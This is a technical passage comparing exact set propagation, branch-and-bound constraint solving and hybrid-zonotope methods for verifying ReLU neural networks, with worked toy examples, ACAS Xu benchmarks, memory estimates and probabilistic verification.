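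Exact set propagation has the same outer loop as the methods they recast, although it doesn't look for a counterexample as those methods do. Bak and colleagues describe the loop as a waiting list of sets. The tool takes a set off the list, propagates it through one neuron, and puts one or two sets back. It compares a set with the unsafe set only after the last layer, and it stops early only if the two overlap. In branch-and-bound terms, every unfinished set has an upper bound of infinity. Set propagation therefore fits the definition of branch and bound only as a search that never prunes.

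The scheme's three parts also omit clause learning, which passes information from one branch to another. In plain branch and bound, the subproblems share only the best output found so far.

### Counting leaves

If both routes are branch and bound, there is a simple argument that constraint solving does no more work than set propagation. When the network is safe, set propagation must check every region before it can return "safe". A leaf of the solver's ReLU-splitting tree fixes the signs of some neurons and leaves the rest open, so it covers every region that agrees with those signs. If every leaf covers at least one region and no two leaves share one, the solver has at most as many leaves as there are regions. Its whole tree is then also no larger than set propagation's, since a tree of two-way splits with L leaves always has 2L − 1 nodes.

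The argument doesn't apply to unsafe networks, where set propagation may stop after one path or a great many. ACAS Xu property 7 allows any input, and Bak and colleagues' tool went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

For safe networks, the doubtful step is the claim that every leaf covers at least one region, because a solver can create a branch that contains no inputs. For example, a network could have one input x between −1 and 1, hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and output y = h₂ − h₁. Its output is never above 0, so it is safe if only outputs of 0.2 or more are unsafe. The network has three regions, which meet at x = 0 and x = 0.5. The fourth combination, with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, contains no inputs because it would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5.

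The triangle for neuron 2 gives h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4, so the first bound on y is 0.25, reached at x = 0. If the solver then splits on neuron 1 but keeps this triangle, the bound stays at 0.25 in both branches: y ≤ (x + 1)/4 ≤ 0.25 with neuron 1 off, and y ≤ (x + 1)/4 − x ≤ 0.25 with it on. Neither branch closes, so the solver splits both on neuron 2 and ends with four leaves, one of them empty. Set propagation needs only three pieces because, with neuron 1 off, it calculates that x − 0.5 is at most −0.5 and doesn't consider the case where neuron 2 is on.

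The solver can avoid the empty leaf by recalculating neuron 2's range after the first split. It then finishes with two leaves, because the triangle for neuron 2 also shrinks in the other branch. In a deeper network, this recalculation may still miss an empty branch. A linear program can determine exactly which signs a neuron may take only if the signs of all unstable neurons in earlier layers are fixed. Otherwise it uses a relaxation, which may contain points even when the true branch is empty.

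A narrower version of the argument holds. If a solver splits in layer order and tests exactly whether both signs are possible before each split, its tree has no more leaves than set propagation has pieces. Such a solver is set propagation with a bound added at every node, and the bound can only remove parts of the tree.

### Leaves that cut across regions

Bunel and colleagues point out that input splitting never creates an empty subproblem, since both halves of a box always contain inputs. But the cuts don't follow the boundaries between regions, so one region may be spread over many boxes. On the two-neuron network with a threshold of 2.5, always halving the longest side took five leaves for four regions.

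The number grows as the threshold approaches the true maximum of 2. Suppose outputs of 2.01 or more are unsafe, and consider a square box of side s, at most 1, in the corner at (1, 1). Since z₂ can take either sign in this box, the triangle gives an upper bound of

y ≤ 2 + s/2,

which is below 2.01 only if s is below 0.02. Always halving the longest side gets there after seven halvings of each input. The corner at (1, −1) needs the same treatment, and the complete proof takes at least 27 leaves. A rule that cuts only x₁ and places every cut as well as possible still needs seven. ReLU splitting needs three, as before, because fixing a neuron's sign removes its relaxation error altogether, whereas a smaller box only reduces it.

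Input splitting can still be a good choice in practice. A smaller box tightens the range of every neuron in every layer, while fixing a sign in layer 5 may do little to tighten the ranges in layers 1 to 4. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small networks with few inputs, if the verifier chose its cuts well. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, choosing cuts by their estimated effect on the bound produced about a tenth as many subproblems as halving the longest side.

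### The cost of each node

A smaller tree saves time only if its nodes don't take too much longer to process. Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per subproblem on the same 20 properties. Planet took 1.5 milliseconds, a mixed-integer solver 17 milliseconds and Reluplex 0.3 seconds. Their own methods, which recalculated the bounds of every neuron with linear programs, took between 1.7 and 2.1 seconds, over a thousand times as long as Planet. They nevertheless beat Planet on ACAS Xu because they visited far fewer subproblems.

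The methods ranked differently on image networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. There, the version that split on neurons and recalculated every bound timed out on all the easier properties, those that a mixed-integer solver finished within 100 seconds. The best method used rough bounds for the hidden neurons, one linear program per subproblem, and a fast rule for choosing the next neuron.

Two searches of the same tree can take very different times. Bak and colleagues ran their tool nnenum and the older NNV on one ACAS Xu instance. Both reported 338,600 paths, but NNV took about 150 times as long. Most of nnenum's improvements avoid solving linear programs. It keeps a sample point with each star set, and if a neuron's input is positive at that point, it needs only one linear program, to find the input's minimum over the set. It also quickly estimates neuron ranges from a zonotope (an affine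 image of a box) that encloses the star set, and it tries to shrink this zonotope after each split. Bak and colleagues note that a comparison using the older implementation would have led to the opposite conclusion about which type of method suits that instance.

### Distance from the unsafe set

Pruning depends on how far the true outputs lie from the unsafe ones. On the two-neuron network, the first upper bound on the output is 3. If only outputs of 3.5 or more are unsafe, constraint solving proves safety without splitting, while set propagation still builds all four pieces.

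| Unsafe outputs | ReLU splitting | Input splitting, longest side first | Set propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 3.5 | 1 leaf | 1 leaf | 4 pieces |
| y ≥ 2.5 | 3 leaves | 5 leaves | 4 pieces |
| y ≥ 2.01 | 3 leaves | at least 27 leaves | 4 pieces |

ACAS Xu property 1 is an extreme case of the first row. It forbids scores above 1,500, and Bak and colleagues report that one network's score is always below 1. A very coarse bound is enough to prove the property there, and they concede that Neurify clearly wins on it. Their own tool explores every path, however far away the unsafe set is.

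Bunel and colleagues varied the margin directly. They trained small networks on compressed images of digits and adjusted the property so that it held, or failed, by amounts between 1 and 10,000. Properties with a large margin in either direction were easy for the solvers, and those with a small margin were significantly harder. Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising too far from this set of only 27 networks. Still, the result is what one would expect from pruning, since a narrow margin requires tight bounds, which require more splits.

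When the network is safe, the amount of computation in set propagation doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the same for 2.01 as for 3.5. This is wasteful when the margin is wide, but a narrow margin requires no extra computation.

If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the network violates the property, and both routes can stop early. The relaxation reaches its maximum at the input (1, 0), where the network's output is 2, so branch and bound has a counterexample before it splits anything. Set propagation can stop after computing the piece with both neurons on, where outputs run from 0 to 2. But the basic method has no way to steer towards unsafe outputs, so it may start with both neurons off, where the output is always 0, and have to continue.

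### Choosing the next split and learning from old ones

Set propagation must split neurons in layer order. A neuron in layer 3 receives an affine function of the network's input only once the signs in layers 1 and 2 are fixed, and until then a star set can't represent what the neuron receives. A constraint solver relaxes undecided neurons, so it can split on any of them.

The freedom to choose the splitting order matters only with pruning. If the search must visit every region, the order doesn't change the number of leaves, but with pruning it can change that number a great deal. In the one-input network above, when the solver keeps its old triangle, splitting on neuron 1 first gives four leaves and splitting on neuron 2 first gives two. There are only two leaves in the second case because y = −h₁ ≤ 0 when neuron 2 is off and y ≤ −0.5 when it is on.

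Processing neurons in layer order can be a handicap in image networks. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting neurons in the sparsest convolutional layer (where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer) often barely improved the bound. Their method therefore splits neurons in that layer only when the other candidates look almost useless. Set propagation must handle every unstable neuron in that layer before moving to the next.

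A ranking of neurons can also mislead when the neurons are correlated. Bunel and colleagues' score estimates the effect of fixing one neuron while the others stay as they are. They built networks in which neurons of the same layer were strongly correlated, so that fixing one shifted the ranges of many others. Their ranking method was among the worst on these networks, and a general mixed-integer solver was the best.

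Constraint solvers can also shrink the tree by learning from failed branches, as NeuralSAT does with its clauses. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a related addition to α,β-CROWN, which derives cutting planes from subproblems it has already verified and uses them to tighten the bounds elsewhere. Exact set propagation has little use for such clauses or cuts. It tests both signs exactly before splitting, so it never enters an impossible combination of signs. If the aim is the complete output set, knowing that a combination is safe doesn't help either, because the method must still compute that combination's outputs.

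### Tools that combine sets with pruning

A set-based tool can also use bounds. At any point it can push the current star set through the remaining layers without splitting, using a relaxation for each unstable neuron. If the enlarged output set does not intersect the unsafe set, the tool can discard the star set along with all the regions it still contains. On the two-neuron network with a threshold of 2.5, the tool would finish with three pieces, which correspond exactly to the three leaves of branch and bound.

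nnenum moved in this direction soon after the exact version that Bak and colleagues tested. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) cites two later papers by Bak, one on "execution-guided overapproximation" and one on "optimized abstraction refinement". The tool now works with several levels of approximation and remains complete. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) adds that it had gained bound propagation similar to CROWN, the method at the core of its main rival.

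NeVer2, another tool based on star sets, uses them as the relaxation in branch and bound. As Brix and colleagues describe it, the tool first propagates an enlarged set. If that set overlaps the unsafe set, the tool looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits an unstable neuron and tries again. It may choose that neuron by the area of its relaxation instead of taking the earliest layer first.

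By 2026, a tool's name or origins were a poor guide to which route it took. According to the descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT propagates zonotopes but splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Vibecheck, which comes from the same university as nnenum, combines star sets and zonotopes with mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU.

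CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses the unsafe set both to decide whether to discard a subproblem and to remove inputs already proven safe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) shows how to do this removal by carrying the unsafe set back to the inputs. The method encloses the outputs in a zonotope that keeps the input's coordinates and adds one for each unstable neuron to represent its approximation error.

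The two-neuron network shows how this works. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, and on that interval ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. Writing the error as a number e between −1 and 1 gives

h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2 and h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₂/2,

y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2.

The errors can add at most 1, so y ≤ x₁ + 2. An output of 2.5 or more therefore requires x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard three quarters of the input square without splitting. In the strip that remains, z₁ and z₂ range only from −0.5 to 2. ReLU(z) now lies between 0.8z and 0.8z + 0.4, and the second pass gives

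y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This is below 2.5, so the network is safe, and the proof needed two passes and no splits. In larger networks, the refinement usually has to be combined with splitting. Koller and colleagues use it in a branch-and-bound loop, where it significantly reduces the number of subproblems. The same coordinates can also be used to find candidate counterexamples. With a threshold of 1.5, the formula for y is largest at x₁ = 1, and every input with x₁ = 1 is in fact a counterexample.

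After the first pass, the method encloses only the inputs that might still be unsafe, so its later sets no longer contain every output the network can produce. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to know more than the verdict. In the example, the second pass covers only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5, and its output set contains nothing below 0.8, although the network outputs 0 over a quarter of the original square.

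## Memory: keeping every set or going depth first

Exact set propagation produces one output set per path, and on ACAS Xu there can be hundreds of thousands of paths. Whether the sets fit in memory depends on how large each one is and how many the tool holds at once. The tool can control that number by changing the order in which it processes the sets.

### The size of one star set

Suppose a star set describes the values of n neurons with p generators, and its polytope P has m constraints. The centre takes n numbers and the generator matrix n × p. Each constraint has p coefficients and a right-hand side, so P takes m(p + 1) numbers. The total is

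n(p + 1) + m(p + 1) = (n + m)(p + 1).

In ACAS Xu, a hidden layer has 50 neurons and the input set has five generators. The input box accounts for 10 constraints and each split adds one, so a set has 50 constraints after 40 splits. Storing it then takes (50 + 50) × 6 = 600 numbers, or 4.8 kB at 8 bytes per number. Bak and colleagues ran nnenum on an instance with 484,555 paths (property 2 on one of the 45 networks). Storing one set of this size for each path would take about 2.3 GB.

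The actual records are slightly larger, because nnenum also keeps a sample point, the range of every neuron in the layer, and an enclosing zonotope with each star set. The zonotope undergoes the same affine maps as the star set, and nnenum stores their shared centre and generators once, so the zonotope adds only the ten numbers for its box. The sample point adds 50 numbers and the ranges add 100, which brings the total to about 760 numbers, or 6 kB.

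The product of n and p matters much more for images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all of them may vary, a single star set over 1,000 neurons needs about 25 MB for its generators alone, and a thousand such sets need 25 GB. In VGG19, a large image classifier, the first layer produces 3.2 million values (64 maps of 224 × 224). With only 100 generators, one set over that layer takes about 2.6 GB before it splits.

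*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports exact results for VGG19 on a machine with 63 GB of memory. This was possible because each input set consisted of one image plus a varying amount of one fixed disturbance, so the set had a single generator. The paper concludes that the size of the input set affects performance more than anything else, and that all methods, including its own, can handle large networks only when the input set is small.

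The same formula covers newer kinds of star set. *NNV3* (2026) describes versions for three-dimensional data, for graphs, and for networks with uncertain weights, all built from a centre, generators and constraints. In the last version, the generators come from the weights that may vary, so p can be large even if the input is fixed.

### Breadth first or depth first

The original star-set method pushes every set through one layer before passing the full list of results to the next. This is close to breadth-first search, so the tool holds all of a layer's sets in memory at once. If 20 neurons split in every branch, the list grows to 2^20, or about a million sets.

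Depth-first search continues with the set that is furthest through the network. When a set splits, the tool follows one half and leaves the other waiting, so at most one set is waiting for each neuron that caused a split on the current path. With the same 20 neurons, the tool holds at most 21 sets. ACAS Xu has 300 neurons, so the tool holds at most 301 sets, which take 1.4 MB at 4.8 kB each. Even if every set had 310 constraints, the most that the input box and 300 splits can produce, they would take about 5 MB.

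Bak and colleagues compared breadth-first and depth-first search on the 180 instances of ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4, with a limit of ten minutes each. In their full results, the breadth-first version solved 90 instances and the depth-first version solved 124. All 34 additional instances are violations of property 2. The depth-first version solved one of these in 0.7 seconds, while the breadth-first version did not finish it in ten minutes. A depth-first search can reach an unsafe output after following a single path, whereas a breadth-first search must first take all its sets through almost the whole network.

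When the network was safe, the two versions took similar times because both had to visit every path. On the slowest safe instance that both solved, breadth-first search took 578 seconds and depth-first search took 537. The experiment shows that depth-first search finds violations sooner. Bak and colleagues did not measure memory use, but they mention depth-first search's smaller waiting list as another known advantage, which can matter when there are many paths.

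Property 7 has hundreds of millions of paths. Two hundred million sets of 4.8 kB each would take almost 1 TB, so a breadth-first version would have run out of memory on an ordinary computer long before it reached the last layer.

### Finished sets

Depth-first search saves this memory only if the tool discards finished output sets. nnenum can discard them because it only reports a verdict, so it checks each set against the unsafe set just once. Anyone who wants the complete output set, for example to see which inputs lead to which outputs, has to keep every set.

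A finished set is somewhat smaller than a set in a hidden layer, because ACAS Xu has only five outputs. It takes (5 + 50) × 6 = 330 numbers. For the instance with 484,555 paths, the alternatives compare as follows:

| What the tool holds | Size of each record | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every set after the last hidden layer | 600 numbers | 2.3 GB |
| Every finished output set | 330 numbers | 1.3 GB |
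| The on/off pattern of every path | 300 bits | 18 MB |
| The depth-first frontier, at most 301 sets | 600 numbers | 1.4 MB |

The third row is a compromise that keeps only the patterns. Each pattern determines its set, so the tool can rebuild the centre, generators and constraints with matrix products, without solving any linear programs. Rebuilding takes some time whenever someone wants to look at a set, but the patterns take about a seventieth of the memory.

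*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) uses such patterns in a different kind of search. The search starts in one region and moves to neighbouring ones by flipping one neuron's bit at a time, using a linear program to check whether any inputs produce the new pattern. Several neighbours can lead to the same region, so the search must store every region it has visited. A splitting tree doesn't need this record, because each region lies at the end of exactly one branch.

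Xu and colleagues criticise methods that push the whole input set through the network because analysis can start only after this computationally demanding pass has finished. The criticism applies to layer-by-layer processing but not to depth-first search, which completes its first output set after one path.

### Running in parallel

Sets on different paths don't depend on each other, so several processor cores can work on them at once. In Bak and colleagues' parallel version, each thread runs a search with its own waiting list. If one thread runs out of work, the others move some of their sets to a shared queue. Memory use grows slowly with the number of threads. Even 96 depth-first frontiers of 1.4 MB each take less than 140 MB together.

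They tested this on the instance with 484,555 paths. In an earlier evaluation by another group, every tool had run out of memory or failed to finish in 55 minutes on this instance. One thread on a laptop took 655 seconds, or about 740 paths per second. A rented server with 48 cores took about 15 seconds. Some of this 44-fold gain came from the server's faster processors, but on both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time, up to the number of physical cores. With all the server's cores in use, the threads spent about 90% of their time propagating sets and the rest on coordination.

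### What constraint solvers hold

Branch and bound also keeps a list of open subproblems, which Bunel and colleagues store with their bounds. The size of each record depends on how the verifier splits. With input splitting, a subproblem is a box, which takes ten numbers in ACAS Xu. With ReLU splitting, the verifier only needs to record whether each neuron is on, off or undecided, which takes 75 bytes for 300 neurons.

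A verifier may also store the range of every neuron to avoid recalculating it. In ACAS Xu this takes 600 numbers, as many as the star set above, so a solver's records are not always smaller. The ranges take much less memory than a star set when many inputs vary, because their size grows only with the number of neurons, while the generator matrix grows with the number of neurons times the number of inputs. For 1,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs, the ranges take 2,000 numbers and the generators of one star set take over 3 million.

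The order of the search also affects the length of a solver's list. Best-first search picks the subproblem whose bound reaches furthest into the unsafe set. It may leave many branches half finished, so its list can become very long. Reluplex searches depth first, so it needs to store only the splits on its current branch. Best-first search can find a counterexample sooner, but when the network is safe, it saves no work unless branches share information. The threshold for discarding a subproblem is fixed from the start, so without shared information the verifier has to close the same subproblems in any order.

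GPUs are a reason to hold many subproblems anyway, because they are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the library behind α,β-CROWN can process hundreds of thousands of open subproblems in a single pass. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a 24 GB GPU in the 2026 competition. In a batch of 100,000 subproblems, each could use at most 240 kB, even if the network took no space. nnenum ran on a machine with no GPU but 256 GB of main memory.

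Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to relieve this limit by dividing the network's weights between two GPUs. In one version, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix only when needed. The bounds were identical, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide fully connected networks. This version also completed a safety proof for a large image classifier using branch and bound.

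A second version divides the calculation as well as the storage. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. But in deeper networks it uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons, which loosens the bounds. The paper's example uses the same two formulas as the two-neuron network above, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which never exceeds 2, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and gives an upper bound of 4. On a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds were off by as much as 792.

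Neither version removes the main bottleneck during branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes α, which the verifier tunes for individual neurons, take up more memory than the weights. Subproblems in a batch can share one copy of the weights, but the slopes that give the best bound differ between subproblems.

Memory comparisons between GPU verifiers can also easily mislead. Their early runs showed a 27-fold memory advantage for the version that divides only the storage. They then found that the ordinary version automatically enlarged its batches, so the two had been doing different amounts of work. Peak memory therefore depends on the batch size as well as the difficulty of the problem.

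### One set for the whole network

A set-based tool can avoid a long list of sets by never splitting. The simplest way is to relax every unstable neuron, and each relaxation adds one variable and three constraints to the star set. If all 300 neurons in ACAS Xu were unstable, the set after the last hidden layer would have 305 generators and 910 constraints and take about 2.4 MB. But the relaxation adds outputs the network never produces, so the result is no longer exact.

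A hybrid zonotope stays exact by including on/off variables in the set itself. It contains all points

x = c + Gξ + Hδ,

where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, each entry of δ is either −1 or 1, and the two satisfy a list of linear equations. Fixing δ leaves an ordinary convex set, so a hybrid zonotope with k on/off variables is a union of up to 2^k convex sets.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) builds the exact graph of each ReLU by intersecting two parallelograms. For a neuron whose input z lies between −2 and 2 and whose output is h, the first parallelogram has corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) in the plane of z and h. The second has the same shape and can be in one of two positions, set by δ. If δ = 1, the parallelograms share only the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where the neuron is on. If δ = −1, they share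 only the edge from (−2, 0) to (0, 0), where the neuron is off.

Each parallelogram needs two generators, so a neuron adds four generators and one on/off variable. It also adds three equations, two to make the parallelograms agree and one to connect the neuron to the previous layer. For a network with N neurons and an input zonotope with p generators, *zonoLAB* (2023), a toolbox for such sets, gives totals of p + 4N generators, N on/off variables and 3N equations. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) finds the same increase per neuron when the input set is a hybrid zonotope, which can be a union of separate pieces.

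For ACAS Xu, this gives 1,205 generators, 300 on/off variables and 900 equations. The complete output set takes about 11 MB, even if the tool stores every zero, while the separate star sets of the instance above take 1.3 GB. The size of this output set does not depend on the number of paths.

Ortiz and colleagues present this linear growth as an advantage over star sets, whose number can grow exponentially, but the comparison covers only the size of the description. To check whether the set contains an unsafe output, the tool must solve a mixed-integer program with one on/off variable per neuron, looking for values of ξ and δ that satisfy all the equations and the unsafe inequalities. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) says that the method transfers the complexity to the solver and that for now it works only on small networks.

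The program can also be poorly suited to the solver. If δ can take any value between −1 and 1, the second parallelogram slides between its two positions, and the points it shares with the first as it slides fill the triangle from the mixed-integer encoding. Ortiz and colleagues use a single range from −a to a for every neuron, and setting a too large weakens the first bound, just as setting M too large does.

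The representation is more useful for answering several questions about one network. Ortiz and colleagues store the set of all input-output pairs, so they can change the input set without rebuilding the rest. They also apply the representation to controllers, where the network's output affects its next input. The description grows linearly with the number of time steps, whereas the number of star sets may multiply at every step. An earlier method, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), needed rapidly growing numbers of generators and on/off variables. It could reduce these numbers, but the reduced sets were larger than the true ones.

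### Sparse star sets

In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues save memory by making each star set smaller. This works because each generator changes only one pixel, so most entries in an image's generator matrix start out as zero. Suppose 3,000 colour values may vary in an image given to VGG16, whose first layer is the same size as VGG19's. A full generator matrix after that layer would take 77 GB. But each filter in the layer covers only 3 × 3 pixels, so one input value affects at most nine positions in each of the 64 maps. That leaves about 1.7 million non-zero entries, or 28 MB if the tool stores each with its position in 16 bytes.

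The matrix fills up in later layers, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image. By the first fully connected layer, all 3,000 inputs may affect every neuron, but the layer has only 4,096 neurons, so a full matrix takes about 98 MB. Memory use therefore peaks in the early layers, where sparse storage helps most. StarV also stores the constraints in sparse form and drops generators that it can express in terms of others. Tran and colleagues say StarV is the only tool that can verify VGG16 on a local computer when up to 3,000 pixels may change.

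Sparse storage does not reduce the number of sets, which still grows with every split in an exact analysis. When the inputs follow a known probability distribution, StarV can discard sets whose probability is below a chosen threshold. This reduces memory use but makes the result approximate, and deciding which sets to discard can take a long time.

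## What an exact output set tells you beyond yes or no

Keeping output sets takes far more memory than discarding them, but the sets can later be used to check other properties, identify unsafe inputs, calculate the probability of an unsafe output, and find which states a controlled system can reach next. Constraint solvers can do most of this in some form too, sometimes in less time.

### Several properties on one input set

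The output range depends on the network and the input set, but not on the unsafe set. On the two-neuron network, trying a new threshold, such as 2.01 or 1.5, requires repeating only the four linear programs that test the finished pieces. The stored pieces also work for any subset of the original input set. Each star set's polytope P is defined in input coordinates, so restricting the inputs to x₂ ≥ 0, for example, means adding that inequality to every P.

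ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2 suit this approach because they cover the same inputs and differ only in which outputs they forbid. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) computed exact output sets for both in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*. A face lattice lists all the faces of a polytope, from its corners and edges up to the polytope itself, and records which faces contain which. To see whether a neuron splits the polytope, the tool calculates the neuron's input at every corner. If the signs differ, it cuts the edges that join positive corners to negative ones and builds the new faces from the old, without solving a linear program. The drawback is that the lattice grows quickly with the number of inputs. A box in n dimensions has 3^n faces, which is 243 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but 59,049 for ten.

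Over all 45 networks, the face-lattice tool took 31,312 seconds for property 1 but only 255 for property 2, where Yang and colleagues say it can reuse the earlier output sets. ReluVal, which splits the input box, took 467 seconds for property 1 and 28,019 for property 2. The face-lattice tool's total was 31,567 seconds and ReluVal's was 28,486, so reuse almost made up for the slow first property. A third property on the same inputs would probably take the face-lattice tool a few more minutes, while ReluVal's time would depend on how hard the property was.

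A solver has to rerun for each new property, but it can reuse the ranges of the hidden neurons, which hold for every property on the same inputs. If all the properties are thresholds on one score, finding the maximum of that score settles them together. A solver can also check several known properties in one run by searching for an input that violates any of them. Stored output sets are therefore most useful when the properties aren't known until later.

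Yang and colleagues suggest dividing a wide range of inputs into small subsets and storing the output set of each, so that later checks become lookups. This seems unrealistic for the whole ACAS Xu input space, where the sets could take up a terabyte or more.

### How many questions repay an enumeration

Measurements that Bak and colleagues published in 2020 allow a rough estimate of when enumeration saves time. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, so nnenum had to visit every path, and its running time is the time for a full enumeration. On network 1-1 (the first number stands for the previous advisory, the second for the time until loss of vertical separation), this took 10 seconds. Neurify took 0.1 seconds for property 1 and 0.6 for property 2, an average of 0.35. Since 10 / 0.35 is about 28.6, someone would need to check 29 such properties for a single enumeration to take less time than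 separate Neurify runs.

The same calculation gives very different results on other networks:

| Network | Full enumeration | Neurify, property 1 | Neurify, property 2 | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 10 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 29 |
| 1-7 | 17 s | 0.1 s | 6 s | 6 |
| 1-8 | 27 s | 0.1 s | 23 s | 3 |
| 3-3 | 84 s | 1 s | over 600 s | property 2 alone is enough |
| 4-2 | 124 s | 3 s | over 600 s | property 2 alone is enough |
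| 5-1 | 48 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 s (violated) | 192 |

On network 3-3, Neurify reached the ten-minute limit on property 2, so enumeration was faster even for a single question. On network 5-1, Neurify found a violation of the property almost at once, so enumeration would save time only over a very large number of questions.

These figures assume that testing the stored sets takes no time. In the experiment with face lattices, property 2 took 0.8% as long as property 1. If testing nnenum's sets took the same share of the enumeration time, each further question on network 1-1 would take about 0.08 seconds, and the break-even point would rise from 29 questions to 37. If a solver answers each question faster than the tool can test its sets, enumeration takes longer in total, however many questions are asked.

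Users also can't know in advance, even from the average, how long the solver will need for the next property. On network 3-3, the solver took 1 second for one property and more than 600 seconds for another on the same inputs. The enumeration took 84 seconds in one run and 83 in the other.

### All the unsafe inputs

A counterexample shows that a network can fail, but not whether it fails at one odd point or over a large part of the input set. Star sets give the complete answer with little extra work. When the verifier adds the unsafe inequalities to P, the points that remain are exactly the unsafe inputs on that path. On the two-neuron network, with outputs of 1.5 or more unsafe, the result is three polytopes:

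| Path | Unsafe inputs | Share of the input square |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | Trapezoid with corners (0.75, −0.75), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 7/64 |
| Only the first on | Triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) | 1/64 |
| Only the second on | Triangle with corners (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75), (1, −1) | 1/64 |
| Both off | None | 0 |

Yang and colleagues computed the exact set of inputs that violate property 2 on ACAS Xu network 1-2 and found that it is a union of 104 polytopes. An engineer could use this description to hand control to a backup system when an input falls in one of the polytopes, or to add examples from them to the training data.

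Computing the exact output set requires enumerating every path, even when one violation is easy to find. On network 2-2, nnenum found a violation of property 2 in 0.8 seconds. It took 119 seconds to verify property 1 over the same inputs, because it had to visit all the paths.

A constraint solver returns one unsafe input at a time, for example (1, 0) on the two-neuron network. To find the rest, it can exclude all inputs with the same on/off pattern before searching again. Excluding only the point itself would never finish, because there are infinitely many unsafe inputs. At (1, 0) both neurons are on, and with that pattern fixed, the linear inequalities describe the trapezoid in the table. The solver then adds the condition that the neurons are not both on. Its next two answers might be (0.9, 1) and (0.9, −1), each of which gives one of the triangles in the same way. The fourth call finds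 no more unsafe inputs.

This method needs one call per unsafe region plus a final one. If the 104 polytopes on network 1-2 belong to 104 different paths, it needs 105 calls. Each call may be slow, but the solver can prune safe regions, so the method should work best when a network has many paths and few lead to unsafe outputs.

If an approximate answer is enough, a relaxation can enclose the unsafe inputs, as in Koller and colleagues' zonotope method. With a threshold of 1.5 on the two-neuron network, the first pass narrows the inputs to x₁ ≥ −0.5 and the second to x₁ ≥ −0.1875. Without splitting, further passes never tighten the bound past x₁ ≥ 1/3. That region covers a third of the square, while the unsafe inputs cover only 9/64 of it, or about 14%.

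### The probability of a violation

If both inputs are uniformly distributed, the shares in the table are also probabilities. They add up to 9/64, so the probability that the output is at least 1.5 is about 0.141. For another distribution, the verifier integrates the probability density over the three polytopes.

This works on paper in two dimensions, but with many inputs, even the volume of a single polytope is hard to compute exactly from its inequalities. The StarV tool can attach probabilities to its star sets and drop the improbable ones. If the dropped sets have a combined probability of 0.01, the violation probability computed from the remaining sets may be up to 0.01 too low.

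*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, a verifier that tightens bounds on the probability of a violation until they can answer the question. PV splits the input space into boxes and computes lower and upper bounds on the output over each box. If these bounds prove that every output from a box is safe, PV subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound on the violation probability. If they prove that every output is unsafe, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound. It then splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable ones. Boxes suit this method because their probabilities are easy to calculate for many distributions.

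On the two-neuron network, the limits on the violation probability start at 0 and 1. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 lowers the upper limit to 1/2, because the output on the left half is at most 4/3. Cutting further, into boxes with sides of 1/4, gives 64 boxes of equal probability. The bounds prove that 8 are unsafe and 46 are safe, and the other 10 lie along the edge of the unsafe set. The probability is therefore between 8/64 and 18/64, or 0.125 and 0.281. Halving the sides again narrows this range to between 0.133 and 0.211, and each further halving cuts the gap in half.

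How small PV must make its boxes depends on the permitted violation probability. If the limit is 0.3, the 64 boxes already prove that the network meets it. If the limit is 0.14, the network exceeds it by less than 0.001, and PV must shrink the boxes along the edge to sides of 1/128 before the lower bound rises above 0.14. If the limit were exactly 9/64, the bounds would keep approaching it without ever proving whether the network meets it. Boetius and colleagues exclude such ties when they prove that their method is complete.

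The same bounds can verify statements about several probabilities. One fairness criterion requires the ratio of a network's approval rate for disadvantaged applicants to its rate for advantaged applicants to be at least some threshold, such as 0.8. PV bounds each probability in the ratio and stops when the resulting bounds on the ratio show whether it meets the threshold.

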